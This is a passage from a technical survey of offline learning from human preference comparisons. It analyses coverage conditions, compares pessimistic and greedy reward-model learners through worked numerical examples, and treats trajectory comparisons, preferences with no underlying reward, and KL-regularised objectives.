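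The correction is therefore reliable only for small changes to the policy. Suppose a learner starts from the policy that changes only the maths response, and picks the best response to each prompt under that policy's worst weights. It drops the longer maths response and adopts the shorter history response. The worst weight for length then becomes +1, and the next round reverses both choices, so the learner alternates between these two policies and never reaches the one that changes both responses. Gradual training avoids such jumps because a small step changes the joint objective and the expected reward under the current worst weights by nearly the same amount.

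### How much less cautious the joint penalty is

Zhang and colleagues prove a lemma showing that their objective treats uncertainty less conservatively than penalties on individual responses do. For the same radius and matrix, the joint penalty on a policy is never larger than the average of the per-response penalties. The proof applies the triangle inequality from above to the difference between each response and a reference response to the same prompt.

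Engineers don't usually take the radius from theory, however. Zhang and colleagues tune its square, choosing among 1, 5, 10 and 15 partly by the reward that the policy earns on validation prompts. An engineer who tunes a per-response penalty in the same way may settle on a smaller radius, and the total penalty may then be no larger than the joint one. The two methods would still distribute the penalty differently, since only the joint penalty lets departures in opposite directions cancel. The earlier methods that the lemma is meant to cover also measure uncertainty by the variance of the rewards from several separately trained reward models. The proof replaces this variance with the inverse-covariance norm, so it doesn't compare the joint penalty with those methods as engineers run them. The evidence for that comparison comes from Zhang and colleagues' experiments with language models.

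A separate problem is that the matrix in their method sums φφᵀ over the single responses in the comparison data, instead of xxᵀ over the differences. The lemma still holds, because the triangle inequality holds for any such matrix, but the norm may no longer reflect what can be learned from the labels. For example, a feature that equals 1 for every response appears well covered in the sum over single responses, although it cancels in every comparison. Ignoring the effect of the regularising constant, summing over single responses can increase a norm by a factor of at most √2, but can reduce it by any factor.

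### When errors cannot cancel

Averaging before taking the norm is appropriate when only the average error matters. Zhao and colleagues study a different objective, which subtracts a regularising penalty for departing from the reference policy. They show that the loss under this objective is at most η times the squared error of the pessimistic reward, averaged over the optimal policy's responses. The error at each response is at most twice the pessimism penalty for that response, so the bound contains the average of D². Errors of opposite sign on two prompts do not cancel when squared, so κ cannot replace D² in this argument. However, the loss falls faster as data accumulate than it does without the regularising penalty.

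The bound of Jin and colleagues contains the average norm, unsquared, but Gabbianelli and colleagues restate their coverage measure as the mean squared norm. The two quantities are not interchangeable, though the restatement still works as an upper bound because the square root of the mean squared norm is never smaller than the average norm.

### The generalised coverage ratio

Gabbianelli and colleagues study problems with many steps and observed rewards, in which both the rewards and the probabilities of the next situation are linear in the features. Like Zhu and colleagues, they average the features first. Their coverage ratio has an exponent c, which is either 1/2 or 1:

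φ̄(π)ᵀ Λ^(−2c) φ̄(π),

where φ̄(π) is the average feature vector along the policy's path and Λ is the covariance of the features in the data. For c = 1/2 this is the square of κ with v = 0 and λ = 0, except that Λ comes from single responses. For c = 1 it contains the inverse covariance squared. In terms of eigenvectors, each squared component of φ̄(π) is divided by the eigenvalue μ when c = 1/2, and by μ² when c = 1.

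The exponent c comes from the algorithm, which uses no explicit pessimism. It searches for the vector Λ^(−c)φ̄(π) by small steps within a ball of fixed radius, and the squared length of that vector is the coverage ratio. With c = 1/2, each step uses Λ^(−1/2), so the learner must know Λ, and hence the policy that produced the data. With c = 1, Λ cancels and the learner can compute each step from samples alone. Gabbianelli and colleagues think a learner could plausibly estimate Λ from part of the data instead and keep the smaller ratio given by c = 1/2.

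The version with c = 1 is the stronger requirement if no eigenvalue exceeds 1, which always holds when no feature vector is longer than 1. The two versions differ most in poorly covered directions. For example, an eigenvalue of 0.01 multiplies a squared component by 100 when c = 1/2 and by 10,000 when c = 1. The table compares both versions with the mean squared norm for a one-step problem that has one prompt and 100 responses, each with its own feature.

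| Data and policy | c = 1/2 | Mean squared norm | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both give every response equally often | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Policy always gives a response that makes up 1% of the data | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| One response makes up 50% of the data and 90% of the policy, and the other 99 share the rest equally | 1.64 | 21.6 | 7.2 |

The ratio with c = 1 can be above or below the mean squared norm, but here it is never below the ratio with c = 1/2. The first row shows an error in the paper, which equates the c = 1 ratio with one plus the chi-squared divergence between the policy's distribution and the data's. When the two distributions are the same, the divergence is zero, so the sum is 1, which is the ratio with c = 1/2.

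The version with c = 1 depends on the units of the features, unlike the version with c = 1/2. Multiplying every feature by 10 divides the c = 1 version by 100.

Averaging first makes the ratio with c = 1/2 small, but the guarantee of Gabbianelli and colleagues uses only part of this advantage, because the number of samples it requires grows with the square of the ratio, and so with κ⁴. In the bound of Zhu and colleagues for the one-step problem, the required number of comparisons grows with κ². In the second row of the table, the policy gives only one response, so averaging first has no benefit, and a ratio of 100 multiplies the number of samples required by Gabbianelli and colleagues' guarantee by 10,000.

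## Why covering one policy is enough with pessimism and not without it

When a learner picks the policy with the highest estimated reward, its result depends on how accurate the estimate is for that policy. The choice isn't known in advance, so a guarantee has to assume all-policy coverage, meaning a moderate κ for every policy the learner might pick. A pessimistic learner needs only single-policy coverage, meaning a moderate κ for the policy it should match.

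Call the learner without a penalty greedy, and its choice π_G. Removing the penalty from the earlier proof leaves a possible overestimate of up to f·κ(π_G) in the bound. When θ* lies in the ellipsoid,

J(π*) − J(π_G) ≤ f·κ(π*) + f·κ(π_G),

compared with 2f·κ(π*) for the pessimistic choice. If the data cover all policies equally well, the two bounds are the same. They separate when some bad policy has a large κ. Jiang and Xie describe the same contrast for a choice among options with observed rewards: the greedy guarantee pays for the largest estimation error over all options, and the pessimistic one only for the uncertainty about the best. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, likewise treat greedy and pessimistic choice as two separate routes from an error in estimated rewards to a bound on lost reward.

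A large upper bound does not prove that the greedy choice fails, since the bound may be loose. In Theorem 3.9, Zhu and colleagues therefore construct a problem where the greedy choice fails and the pessimistic choice succeeds.

### Four responses and one decisive comparison

The problem has one prompt, four responses and true weights θ* = (−1, 0.1, 0.9). We can think of the first feature as marking a false claim and the second polite wording. No response has the third feature. Its weight is included only so that the three weights sum to zero, as Zhu and colleagues require.

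Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between a₁ and a₂, and one is between a₂ and a₃. Σ_D is then diagonal, with entries 1/n, (n − 1)/n and 0. Since no response uses the third feature, we can leave it out of the norm and set λ = 0. The reference vector is v = 0, which is also the feature vector of a₃. For n = 500:

| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons that include it | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
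| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 499 | 22.4 |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | 500 | 22.4 |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 |

Labellers saw a₁ and a₂ often, but almost always compared them with each other. Both responses contain the false claim, so these comparisons provide no information about how much the claim lowers a response's reward. The only evidence for that is the single comparison of a₂ with a₃.

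In that comparison a₂ is worse by 1, so the labeller prefers it with probability σ(−1), or about 0.27. If this happens, the only term in the likelihood that involves θ₁ directly is σ(θ₁). This term keeps rising as θ₁ grows, so the estimate θ̂₁ becomes as large as the length limit B = 2 allows. With θ̂₂ at its true value of 0.1, θ̂₁ is about 1.36, although the true weight is −1. The estimated rewards of the four responses are then 1.46, 1.36, 0 and 0.1.

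The greedy learner picks a₁ and loses 1.0. If random noise in the other labels had made θ̂₂ negative, it would have picked a₂ and lost 1.1. The estimate for a₁ exceeds the estimate for a₄ by θ̂₁, and the estimate for a₂ exceeds the estimate for a₃ by the same amount, so the learner picks a response with the false claim whenever θ̂₁ is positive.

### Why more of the same comparisons do not help

More comparisons of a₁ with a₂ improve only the estimate of θ₂. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the greedy learner's average loss is about 0.31 at n = 10 and 0.28 at n = 500, and it approaches 0.27 as n grows. By Theorem 3.9, the average loss is at least 0.1 for every n above 1.

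The published proof covers only n above 500, because it first uses the many labels on a₁ and a₂ to keep θ̂₂ below 0.5. That step is unnecessary, since the sign of θ̂₁ determines the outcome. The exception is when a₁ wins nearly all of its comparisons with a₂, for example six out of six. The length limit then lets a large θ̂₂ push θ̂₁ below zero despite the misleading label. The probability of such a run is never much above 2 per cent, so the average loss stays above 0.26 for every n ≥ 2.

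The result depends on the number of comparisons between a₂ and a₃ staying at one as n grows. With five comparisons, the chance that most of them go the wrong way is 12 per cent, and with eleven it is 5 per cent. If they always made up 1 in 500 of the data, a dataset of 50,000 would contain about 100 of them, and the greedy learner would almost never go wrong.

An earlier result by Rashidinejad and colleagues, for observed rewards, is similar. For every dataset size from 500 upwards, they find a problem, possibly a different one for each size, in which the best option makes up at least 90 per cent of the data and the greedy choice still has an expected loss of nearly 0.3. The two results rule out a guarantee for a greedy learner that depends only on the sample size and the coverage of the best policy. They don't imply that a greedy learner would keep failing as it gets more data from a fixed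 source.

### The pessimistic scores

To compute the penalties, set C = γ = 1 and δ = 0.05 and count all three features in d. The radius at n = 500 is then √((3 + 3.0)/500), or about 0.11. After the misleading label, the scores are:

| Response | Estimated reward | Penalty f·κ | Pessimistic score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1.46 | 2.45 | −0.99 | −0.9 |
| a₂ | 1.36 | 2.45 | −1.09 | −1 |
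| a₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | 0.10 | 0.11 | −0.01 | 0.1 |

The pessimistic learner rejects both responses with the false claim at every n. Their κ grows like √n while f shrinks like 1/√n, so the penalty stays near 2.45 however many labels there are on a₁ and a₂.

The penalty for a₄ shrinks as n grows. At n = 500 it is still slightly larger than a₄'s estimated lead over a₃, so the learner picks a₃ and loses 0.1. With θ̂₂ = 0.1, a₄ starts to score higher than a₃ at about n = 600, and its score reaches 0.08 at n = 10,000. This threshold depends heavily on the constants. For L = √2 and B = 2, the γ used in the proof is about 0.0035, which raises the threshold from 600 to about 50 million. Until then, the loss is at most 0.1 as long as θ* lies in the ellipsoid, because a₃ has κ = 0 and the learner can always choose it.

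The theorem bounds the pessimistic learner's loss by a constant times log(1/δ)/√n. This follows from the general guarantee because κ(a₄) is close to 1. Zhu and colleagues give κ(a₄) as n/(n − 1), but it should be √(n/(n − 1)). At n = 500, their formula gives 1.002 and the corrected one gives 1.001.

They also simulated the example with n between 10 and 500, with 100 runs at each sample size. The error of the estimated weights in the Σ_D norm shrank as n grew, but the greedy policy did not become good. The pessimistic policy's loss fell towards zero.

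An estimate can converge in this norm and still mislead because errors in the first weight add so little to it. After a misleading label at n = 500, θ̂₁ is off by 2.36, which adds only 2.36/√500, or about 0.11, to the norm. The radius affects how fast the pessimistic loss falls. With C = γ = 1, its average would fall only from about 0.09 at n = 10 to 0.06 at n = 500. The simulated problem was built to separate the two learners, so it isn't evidence of how often real comparison data have this shape.

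### A response that nobody compared

The best response, a₄, does not appear in the data at all, so its density ratio is infinite. Its κ is nevertheless about 1, because its features equal a difference that labellers tested 499 times:

φ(a₄) − φ(a₃) = (0, 1, 0) = φ(a₁) − φ(a₂).

If the reward is linear, politeness adds the same amount to an accurate response as to a false one, so comparisons of a polite false response with a plain false one determine how much better a₄ is than a₃. If labellers valued politeness in false responses but disliked it in accurate ones, the estimate for a₄ would be wrong, and more comparisons of a₁ with a₂ would reduce the estimated uncertainty without correcting the error.

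In this example, the pessimistic learner rejects the two responses that labellers saw most and, with enough data, picks the one they never saw. This conflicts with a common description of pessimism. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) explains pessimistic maximum likelihood as lowering the estimated reward of responses that rarely appear in the data, which is accurate in many problems where each response has its own feature.

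*Iterative Data Smoothing* instead proposes gradually replacing each label with the model's own predicted probability, so that rarely seen comparisons hardly change the reward. In this linear example, with zero initial weights and small steps, this would leave θ̂₁ slightly above zero instead of at 1.36. The greedy learner would still pick a₁ or a₂, because it does so for any positive θ̂₁. Shrinking an unreliable weight towards zero therefore does not have the same effect as subtracting a penalty from the scores of the responses that depend on it.

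### A different reference vector reverses the result

The pessimistic learner's success depends on setting v = 0. Zhu and colleagues' rule of thumb would instead set v to the features of a₂, which appears in every comparison. Then a₂ would have κ = 0, a₁ would have κ of about 1, and a₃ and a₄ would each have κ of about 22.4.

At n = 500, the pessimistic learner then picks a₂ and loses 1.1, even if the decisive label is correct. In that case θ̂₁ is about −1.46 and the estimated gain of a₄ over a₂ is 1.56, which is less than the penalty of 2.45. With θ̂₂ = 0.1, the learner switches from a₂ to a₁ at about n = 600 and still loses 1.0. The greedy learner, which ignores v, chooses wrongly in only about 27 per cent of datasets.

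The general guarantee, Theorem 3.2 of Zhu and colleagues, still holds with this v, but its bound is 2 × 0.11 × 22.4, or about 4.9, which is larger than any possible loss in the example. Single-policy coverage therefore depends on both the good policy and the reference. If an engineer uses a familiar but bad response as the reference, the learner may always choose it.

Jiang and Xie mention another cautious rule, which picks the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, the most by which some other policy could turn out better. Regret compares policies with one another, so v cancels. In this example, however, the rule also picks a₁ after the misleading label. At n = 500, the worst-case regret is about 1.1 for a₁ and above 1.3 for a₃ and a₄.

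### When the best response is the badly covered one

If the first weight changes from −1 to 1, and the third to −1.1 so that the weights still sum to zero, the rewards of a₁ to a₄ become 1.1, 1, 0 and 0.1, and a₁ is now the best response. With v back at 0 and the same pairs, the greedy learner picks a₁ or a₂ whenever the decisive label is correct, which happens 73 per cent of the time. The pessimistic learner always picks a₃ or a₄, losing at least 1.0, because the penalty of 2.45 is larger than any estimated reward that the length limit allows.

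*A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which both rules miss the best response. There are three responses, each with its own feature. Labellers always prefer the best to the second-best and the second-best to the worst. Nearly all comparisons are between the second-best and the worst, and the few others are between the best and the second-best. Kim and colleagues prove that, with the weights limited to length 1, the maximum-likelihood estimate ranks the second-best response first if the common comparison is more than 2e³ (about 40) times as frequent as the rare one.

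With 990 comparisons of the common pair and 10 of the rare one, the estimated rewards are about 0.02 for the best response, 0.69 for the second-best and −0.72 for the worst, so the greedy learner picks the second-best. All ten labels on the rare pair favoured the best response, but the estimate's length is limited and the other 990 labels have more influence on its direction. Pessimism cannot correct this choice, because the best response also has the larger penalty. If v is the feature vector of the second-best response, κ is 0 for that response and √(1,000/10) = 10 for the best.

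Part of this failure is unrelated to coverage. Labellers whose choices never vary correspond to infinite reward gaps in the Bradley-Terry model, so no weight vector of limited length describes them, and the theorem of Zhu and colleagues doesn't apply. With a length limit of 5 instead of 1, the maximum-likelihood estimate from the same labels would put the best response first. Kim and colleagues present the example as an argument against relying on a preference model. Their method uses linear programming to find rewards that agree with the labels, and it can identify the best response here because the labels never conflict. In the four-response example, rewards that agreed with the misleading label would rank a₂ at least as high as a₃, and rewards could agree with all the conflicting labels on a₁ and a₂ only if those two responses had equal rewards.

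The coverage problem remains even when the Bradley-Terry model is correct. Suppose the comparisons are still split 990 and 10, the best response is better than the second-best by 0.5, and the estimate is exactly right. With d = 3 and the other constants as before, f is about 0.077 and the penalty for the best response is about 0.77. The best response then scores −0.27 and the second-best scores 0, so the learner chooses the second-best, which is worse by 0.5.

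The bound allows a loss of up to 1.55 here because the best response has a κ of 10, so there is no contradiction. The guarantee also holds against any other comparator. The second-best response has κ = 0, so the learned policy is at least as good as that response with probability 1 − δ. Rashidinejad and colleagues have a matching result for observed rewards, in which the pessimistic choice performs nearly as well as any option the data cover.

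More data would eventually change the choice. The penalty equals √(6/m), where m is the number of direct comparisons between the best and the second-best response, so it falls below 0.5 once m exceeds 24. Reaching that point would take about 1,400 more comparisons if they were collected in the old proportions, but about 14 if they were all between these two responses.

### Whether pessimism is the better rule overall

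The four-response problem and its mirror image, with the first weight positive, use the same pairs, and without labels nobody can tell which of the two applies. At n = 500 and with v = 0, the average losses are:

| Rule | False claim lowers the reward | False claim raises the reward | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Pessimistic | 0.06 | 1.06 | 0.56 |

Across the two problems, the greedy rule has a better worst-case result and a better average than pessimism. Pessimism does better only in the problem where the data cover the best response.

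*On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reaches a related conclusion for a finite set of options with observed rewards. It studies rules that add a multiple of the uncertainty to each estimate, subtract it, or ignore it. All of these rules, including the optimistic ones, are optimal by the usual worst-case standard, because that standard includes problems in which the best option is the least tested, and no rule does well on those. To justify pessimism, Xiao and colleagues introduce a weighted criterion that accounts for how hard it is to estimate the value of the best option in each problem. The theory of Zhu and colleagues does something similar by considering only problems in which κ(π*) is below a given limit.

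The greedy rule can also perform better on average, as *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) finds on synthetic problems drawn from a known prior distribution. In theory this must happen if the estimates are the expected rewards given the prior and the data, because picking the highest estimate then maximises the average reward. Such an estimate already accounts for how little evidence there is about a rarely tested response. The maximum-likelihood estimate in the four-response example does not, and a single label raises θ̂₁ to the limit.

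## Settings that need more coverage, or less

The bound 2f·κ(π*) applies when the policy gives one response to each prompt, the labels reflect a reward, and the learner seeks the highest expected reward. Longer tasks and preferences without a reward require more coverage, because each label then contains less information about a policy's value. A penalty for departing from a reference policy usually reduces the coverage needed, because it replaces the best policy with a target that the data cover better.

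### Comparing whole trajectories

When a policy acts for H steps and labellers compare two complete trajectories that begin in the same situation, the probability of a preference depends on the difference in total reward. If each step's reward is linear in known features, the total reward is linear in the sum of those features over the trajectory. We can then compute Σ_D from differences between these sums, and Theorem 5.2 of Zhu and colleagues has the same form as their one-step theorem. The target vector is the feature sum averaged over the optimal policy's trajectories, minus a reference vector.

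Theorem 5.2 assumes that the learner knows the transition probabilities, which determine the next situation from the current one and the action. The learner needs them to compute a candidate policy's average features, which depend on the situations the policy leads to. Text generation meets this assumption because the next situation is the text so far plus the new word. Longer trajectories make the labels less informative in the worst case. The gap in total reward can reach 2HLB, so the factor 1/γ in the confidence radius is about 22,000 for five steps with LB = 1, the same as for one step with LB = 5.

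The per-step density ratio compares how often the target policy and the data take an action in a given situation at a given step, while the trajectory density ratio compares the probabilities they give to a complete trajectory. Suppose the situation never changes, the data policy picks between two actions with equal probability at each of 20 steps, and the target policy always picks the first. The largest per-step ratio is 2, but the trajectory ratio is 2²⁰, or about a million. Zhan and colleagues state that over H steps, a per-step ratio of C can go with a trajectory ratio of Cᴴ. The example in their proof gives an infinite trajectory ratio, but independent choices at each step, as in the 20-step case, give Cᴴ exactly.

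Zhan and colleagues then prove that per-step coverage is not enough, even when the total reward is a sum of step rewards. A two-step version of their example has actions a and b, and a dataset split equally between trajectories that take a then b and trajectories that take b then a. Each action makes up half of the data at each step, so no policy has a per-step ratio above 2. Suppose that at both steps, either a earns 1 and b earns 0, or b earns 1 and a earns 0. Both kinds of trajectory have a total reward of 1 in either case, so each label is equally likely to favor either trajectory in the pair. Always taking a earns 2 under the first reward and 0 under the second. For any policy, the losses under the two rewards add up to 2, so every learner has an expected loss of at least 1 under one of them, however many comparisons it has.

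This problem shows up in the coefficient κ if its features describe whole trajectories. Suppose the two features record whether the policy took a at the first step and at the second. The compared trajectories differ only along (1, −1), while the policy that always takes a differs from the data's average by (0.5, 0.5). No comparison tests this second direction, so κ is 0.71/√λ, which grows without limit as λ approaches 0.

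With the random 20-step data, κ is small even though the trajectory ratio is about a million. Each of the 20 features has a mean squared difference of 0.5 between compared trajectories, and the differences are independent across steps. The target exceeds the data's average by 0.5 in every feature, so κ² = 20 × 0.25/0.5 = 10 and κ is about 3.2. The square root of the trajectory ratio, 1,024, is an upper bound on κ. Data that vary the steps independently can determine the value of a trajectory they almost never contain, provided the reward is a sum over steps.

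This shortcut does not work if the reward depends on the trajectory as a whole. A mathematical proof, for example, may be worthless if any step is wrong. If only the all-a trajectory earned a bonus, about one random trajectory in a million would earn it. For rewards of this kind, Zhan and colleagues prove that when the trajectory ratio can be as large as C, every learner loses at least on the order of √((C − 1)/n) on some problem, once n is large enough. Their upper bound depends on C and n in nearly the same way.

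### Unknown transitions and a method that engineers can run

When the transition probabilities are unknown, Zhan and colleagues take the worst case over transition models as well as rewards. The guarantee gains a second term, which is proportional to H times the largest total reward and includes a coverage coefficient for the transitions. This coefficient compares a candidate model's average error along the target policy's path with its root-mean-square error on the data.

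This second coefficient needs only per-step coverage because the dataset records the next situation after every action, so the learner can estimate each transition separately. But labellers give only one preference for the entire trajectory, which a learner cannot always divide among the steps, as the two-trajectory example showed.

Finding the policy with the best worst case is computationally hard when the rewards and transitions are neural networks. Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replace the search over a confidence set with a game between a policy and a reward model. Each round first adjusts the reward model to lower the policy's expected reward relative to the data's trajectories, with a penalty if the model's reward gaps between pairs of those trajectories differ from the maximum-likelihood estimate. The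 policy then shifts towards actions that do better under the new reward, and the final policy is an average over the rounds.

Suppose the penalty's weight is W and the trajectory ratio is at most W, meaning that no trajectory is more than W times as likely under the policy as in the data. Any change from the estimated rewards that lowers the policy's relative reward then adds at least as much penalty, so no change can lower the sum of the two. If the policy produces trajectories that the data lack, lowering their rewards adds no penalty. The weight therefore determines how far a policy can move from the data before a change in the rewards can lower the sum.

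Kang and Oh prove a sample-size guarantee for unknown transitions, but they still assume a bounded trajectory ratio. Their method makes the computation practical without reducing the coverage requirement. It can use additional unlabeled trajectories, which are easier to collect than comparisons, to estimate the penalty and the transitions. In continuous control tasks, it performed about as well as the best existing methods.

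### Comparing single steps by their long-run value

Labellers can also compare two actions in the same situation. In the version that Zhu and colleagues analyse, labellers judge each action by its long-run value Q*, the expected total reward from taking that action and then acting optimally. This is difficult because they must anticipate the best continuation. If Q* is linear in known features, the error in its estimated weights satisfies the same bound as in the one-step problem, and when the comparisons cover every direction well, the learner can simply choose the action with the highest estimated value.

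Zhu and colleagues have no pessimistic method for this setting when coverage is poor, and they leave the problem open. A pessimistic learner needs a lower bound on the value of the policy it will actually follow, but the labels provide information about Q*, which assumes optimal choices later. For example, suppose stopping now earns 0.5, while continuing leads to a choice between one action that earns 1 and another that earns −1. The Q* value of continuing is 1, and with many comparisons the learner can accurately estimate its advantage of 0.5 over stopping.

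But if nobody has compared the two later actions, a learner that continues must guess and earns 0 on average. Stopping would have earned 0.5, and the data cover that policy well. Lowering the estimate of Q* by its uncertainty doesn't help, because the labels determine the first comparison precisely. The relevant uncertainty is about the learner's own next choice, so the one-step guarantee against any well-covered policy no longer holds.

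Zhan and colleagues avoid lower bounds altogether. Their learner takes the action with the highest estimated long-run value in each situation, and their guarantee compares it only with the optimal policy. The coverage coefficient compares the squared error in value gaps under two distributions. One takes the situations that the optimal policy visits and pairs its action with an action drawn uniformly at random, and the other is the distribution of the data. This coefficient is at most the product of three quantities:

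- the largest density ratio for situations, between the optimal policy and the data;
- the largest density ratio for the optimal action, on one side of the compared pairs;
- one divided by the number of actions times the smallest probability of any action on the other side.

The last quantity is needed because the learner is greedy. Overestimating any alternative can lead it to choose wrongly, so the data must include all the alternatives. With ten actions, this quantity is 1 if the second action in each pair is uniformly random, and 100 if some action appears second only once in a thousand pairs. The data need not cover situations that the optimal policy never reaches. These requirements suit practice fairly well, since an engineer can often choose which actions to show labellers but has less control over which situations arise.

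The result also requires a margin condition, which limits how often the best action is only slightly better than another. In the situations the optimal policy visits, the probability that an action is worse than the best one by a positive amount less than α must be at most (α/α₀)^β. A large β means near-ties are rare. When every inferior action is worse by at least some fixed amount, β is infinite.

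| β | Loss shrinks like | Increase in n for a tenfold smaller loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−1/3) | 1,000 times |
| 2 | n^(−1/2) | 100 times |
| 4 | n^(−2/3) | 32 times |
| ∞ | 1/n | 10 times |

The guarantee is weaker than the usual 1/√n when β is below 2 and stronger when β is above 2. The bound also grows in proportion to the number of actions and the number of steps.

Step comparisons have an advantage in long tasks because the gap in long-run value between two actions can be much smaller than the gap in total reward between two trajectories. If each of 20 steps earns up to 1, the total can reach 20, and the factor corresponding to 1/γ is about 485 million for trajectory comparisons. If a single bad action never reduces long-run value by more than 2, the factor for step comparisons is about 9.5.

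### Preferences without an underlying reward

Under a reward model, if labellers usually prefer A to B and B to C, they must also usually prefer A to C. Real groups of people can violate this. Suppose a third of labellers rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so no assignment of rewards can describe these preferences.

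The natural target in this case is a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy. Such a policy always exists if it can choose responses at random, and here it gives each response a third of the time. It is an equilibrium strategy of a two-player zero-sum game in which each player submits a response and the labeller picks the winner.

In *When Are Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games Solvable?*, Cui and Du (2022) show that data covering only the equilibrium strategies are not enough to learn an equilibrium. For example, with preferences, if response A beats every other response, the equilibrium is for both players to submit A. Data that cover only this pair compare A with itself, so they provide no evidence that A beats any other response.

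Cui and Du instead require unilateral coverage, which means the data must cover each player's equilibrium strategy paired with every strategy of the other player. For preferences, the data must compare the target policy with every opponent, because a single opponent that beats it would show that it is not an equilibrium. Pairs that do not involve the target are unnecessary, so with ten responses and a single winner, only 9 of the 45 possible pairs are needed.

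Indirect evidence helps only if the preferences come from a reward or have some other structure. In the earlier chain of four responses, comparisons of A with B, B with C and C with D determined the reward gap between A and D. Without such structure, the same comparisons give no information about whether A beats D. A pessimistic learner that scores each policy by its lowest possible win rate would score A at 0, even if A had won most of its comparisons with B and C.

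*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) applies this requirement to language models, in a game that also penalizes both players for departing from a reference model. Known features can again reduce the requirement if they predict the winner of each pair. The relevant coverage is then the largest inverse-covariance norm over all opponents, rather than the norm of one average difference.

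### Staying close to a reference policy

When engineers train a language model on a learned reward, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, often the model they started from. The standard penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own responses. The objective becomes

J_η(π) = E[r(s,a)] − (1/η)·KL(π‖π_ref),

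where a larger η, the inverse temperature, means a weaker penalty. As before, the best policy is proportional to π_ref(a|s)·exp(η·r(s,a)). In what follows, rewards lie between 0 and 1 and π_ref also generated the data, as Zhao and colleagues assume.

The penalty makes the loss less sensitive to small errors in the estimated reward. For this objective, a policy π falls short of the optimum π*_η by exactly KL(π‖π*_η)/η, averaged over prompts. If two responses are equally good and equally likely under the reference, and η = 5, an error of 0.1 in the estimated reward gap makes the learned policy give one of them 62 per cent of the time and lose about 0.006. With an error of 0.01, the loss is about 0.00006. The loss is roughly proportional to the squared error, so it can shrink like 1/n when the error shrinks like 1/√n.

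Zhao and colleagues prove that a pessimistic learner achieves this rate with single-policy coverage. To bring the loss below a small ε, it needs on the order of

η·D²·log N/ε

samples. Here D² is the squared error ratio from earlier, averaged over the optimal policy's responses, and log N measures the size of the class of possible rewards (roughly the number of features, for linear rewards). Earlier results either needed on the order of 1/ε² samples or required coverage of all policies.

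Because the reward estimates are pessimistic, the proof requires the data to cover only the optimal policy. The loss is at most η times the mean squared reward error under some policy between the optimal one and the learned one. In general, this intermediate policy might favour poorly covered responses whose rewards the learner overestimates. With pessimistic estimates, all errors are underestimates, so moving from the optimal policy towards the learned one takes probability away from the responses with the largest errors. The mean squared error is therefore highest under the optimal policy.

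Their lower bound shows that the dependence on coverage is real. It uses a problem with two responses, a rare one that makes up 1/C of the data and a common one whose reward is lower by just enough to offset the difference in frequency. With C = 10 and η = 10, the reward gap is about 0.22, and the optimal policy gives each response about half the time. Raising or lowering the rare response's reward by 0.05 changes its optimal probability to 62 or 38 per cent, but only a tenth of the samples help to distinguish the two cases.

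In general, detecting a shift of size Δ takes on the order of C/Δ² samples, and misjudging the shift produces a loss on the order of η·Δ². For small ε, every method therefore needs on the order of η·C/ε samples per prompt in the worst case. The construction requires C to be at most e^(η/4), because a stronger penalty would prevent the optimal policy from giving such a rare response half the time.

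Zhao and colleagues extend these results to comparisons. These determine the reward r only up to a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels when the probabilities π_ref·exp(η·r) are normalized, so the analysis needs no reference vector. It measures coverage by the error left after subtracting the best such constant. The number of comparisons needed again grows like 1/ε, and their lower bound for small ε is again proportional to η·C/ε. Their theorem states the upper bound with the smaller of D² and the largest density ratio, but the last step of the proof establishes it only for D².

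### What the regularised loss leaves out

The faster rate applies to the regularised objective, and a policy can be optimal for that objective while earning a low reward. Suppose the best response has reward 1, the only alternative has reward 0, and the reference policy gives the best response 1 per cent of the time. For this example, the table describes the policy that is optimal for the regularised objective, so its loss on that objective is zero by definition.

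| η | Probability of the best response | Expected reward given up | Largest density ratio | e^η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.97 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 60% | 0.40 | 60 | 148 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 0.004 | 99.6 | 22,026 |

At η = 1, the target hardly ever gives the rare response, so the data cover the target easily, but the target also misses nearly all of the available reward. At η = 10, the target almost always gives the best response, and its density ratio is close to 100, the ratio for a policy that always gives that response.

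The faster rate also disappears if we use the penalty only as a means to high reward. The optimal regularised policy's reward is at least that of any comparator π minus KL(π‖π_ref)/η. To guarantee a shortfall of at most ε, we need η to be at least KL(π‖π_ref)/ε. Substituting this value into η/ε gives KL(π‖π_ref)/ε², so the number of samples is again on the order of 1/ε².

### When a greedy choice is enough

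The KL penalty can also make pessimism unnecessary. If the estimated rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy proportional to π_ref·exp(η·r) can give no response more than e^η times as often as the reference does. This holds for the optimal policy, for the greedy policy that uses the plain estimate, and for every policy between them. The mean squared reward error under any of these policies is therefore at most e^η times the mean squared error on the data. Using this in the bound of Zhao and colleagues for the intermediate policy gives a greedy learner a loss of at most

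η·e^η·(mean squared error under π_ref).

The error on the data shrinks like 1/n whichever policy is optimal, so the greedy learner also needs only on the order of 1/ε samples. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves results of this kind for both the Bradley-Terry model and preferences without an underlying reward. Its bounds include a factor exponential in η.

The greedy learner in the earlier four-response example failed because one misleading label could move all of its probability to a bad response. The KL penalty limits that move, so it partly replaces pessimism. All-policy coverage is still necessary, but the penalty restricts the learner to policies that the reference data already cover, with a density ratio of at most e^η.

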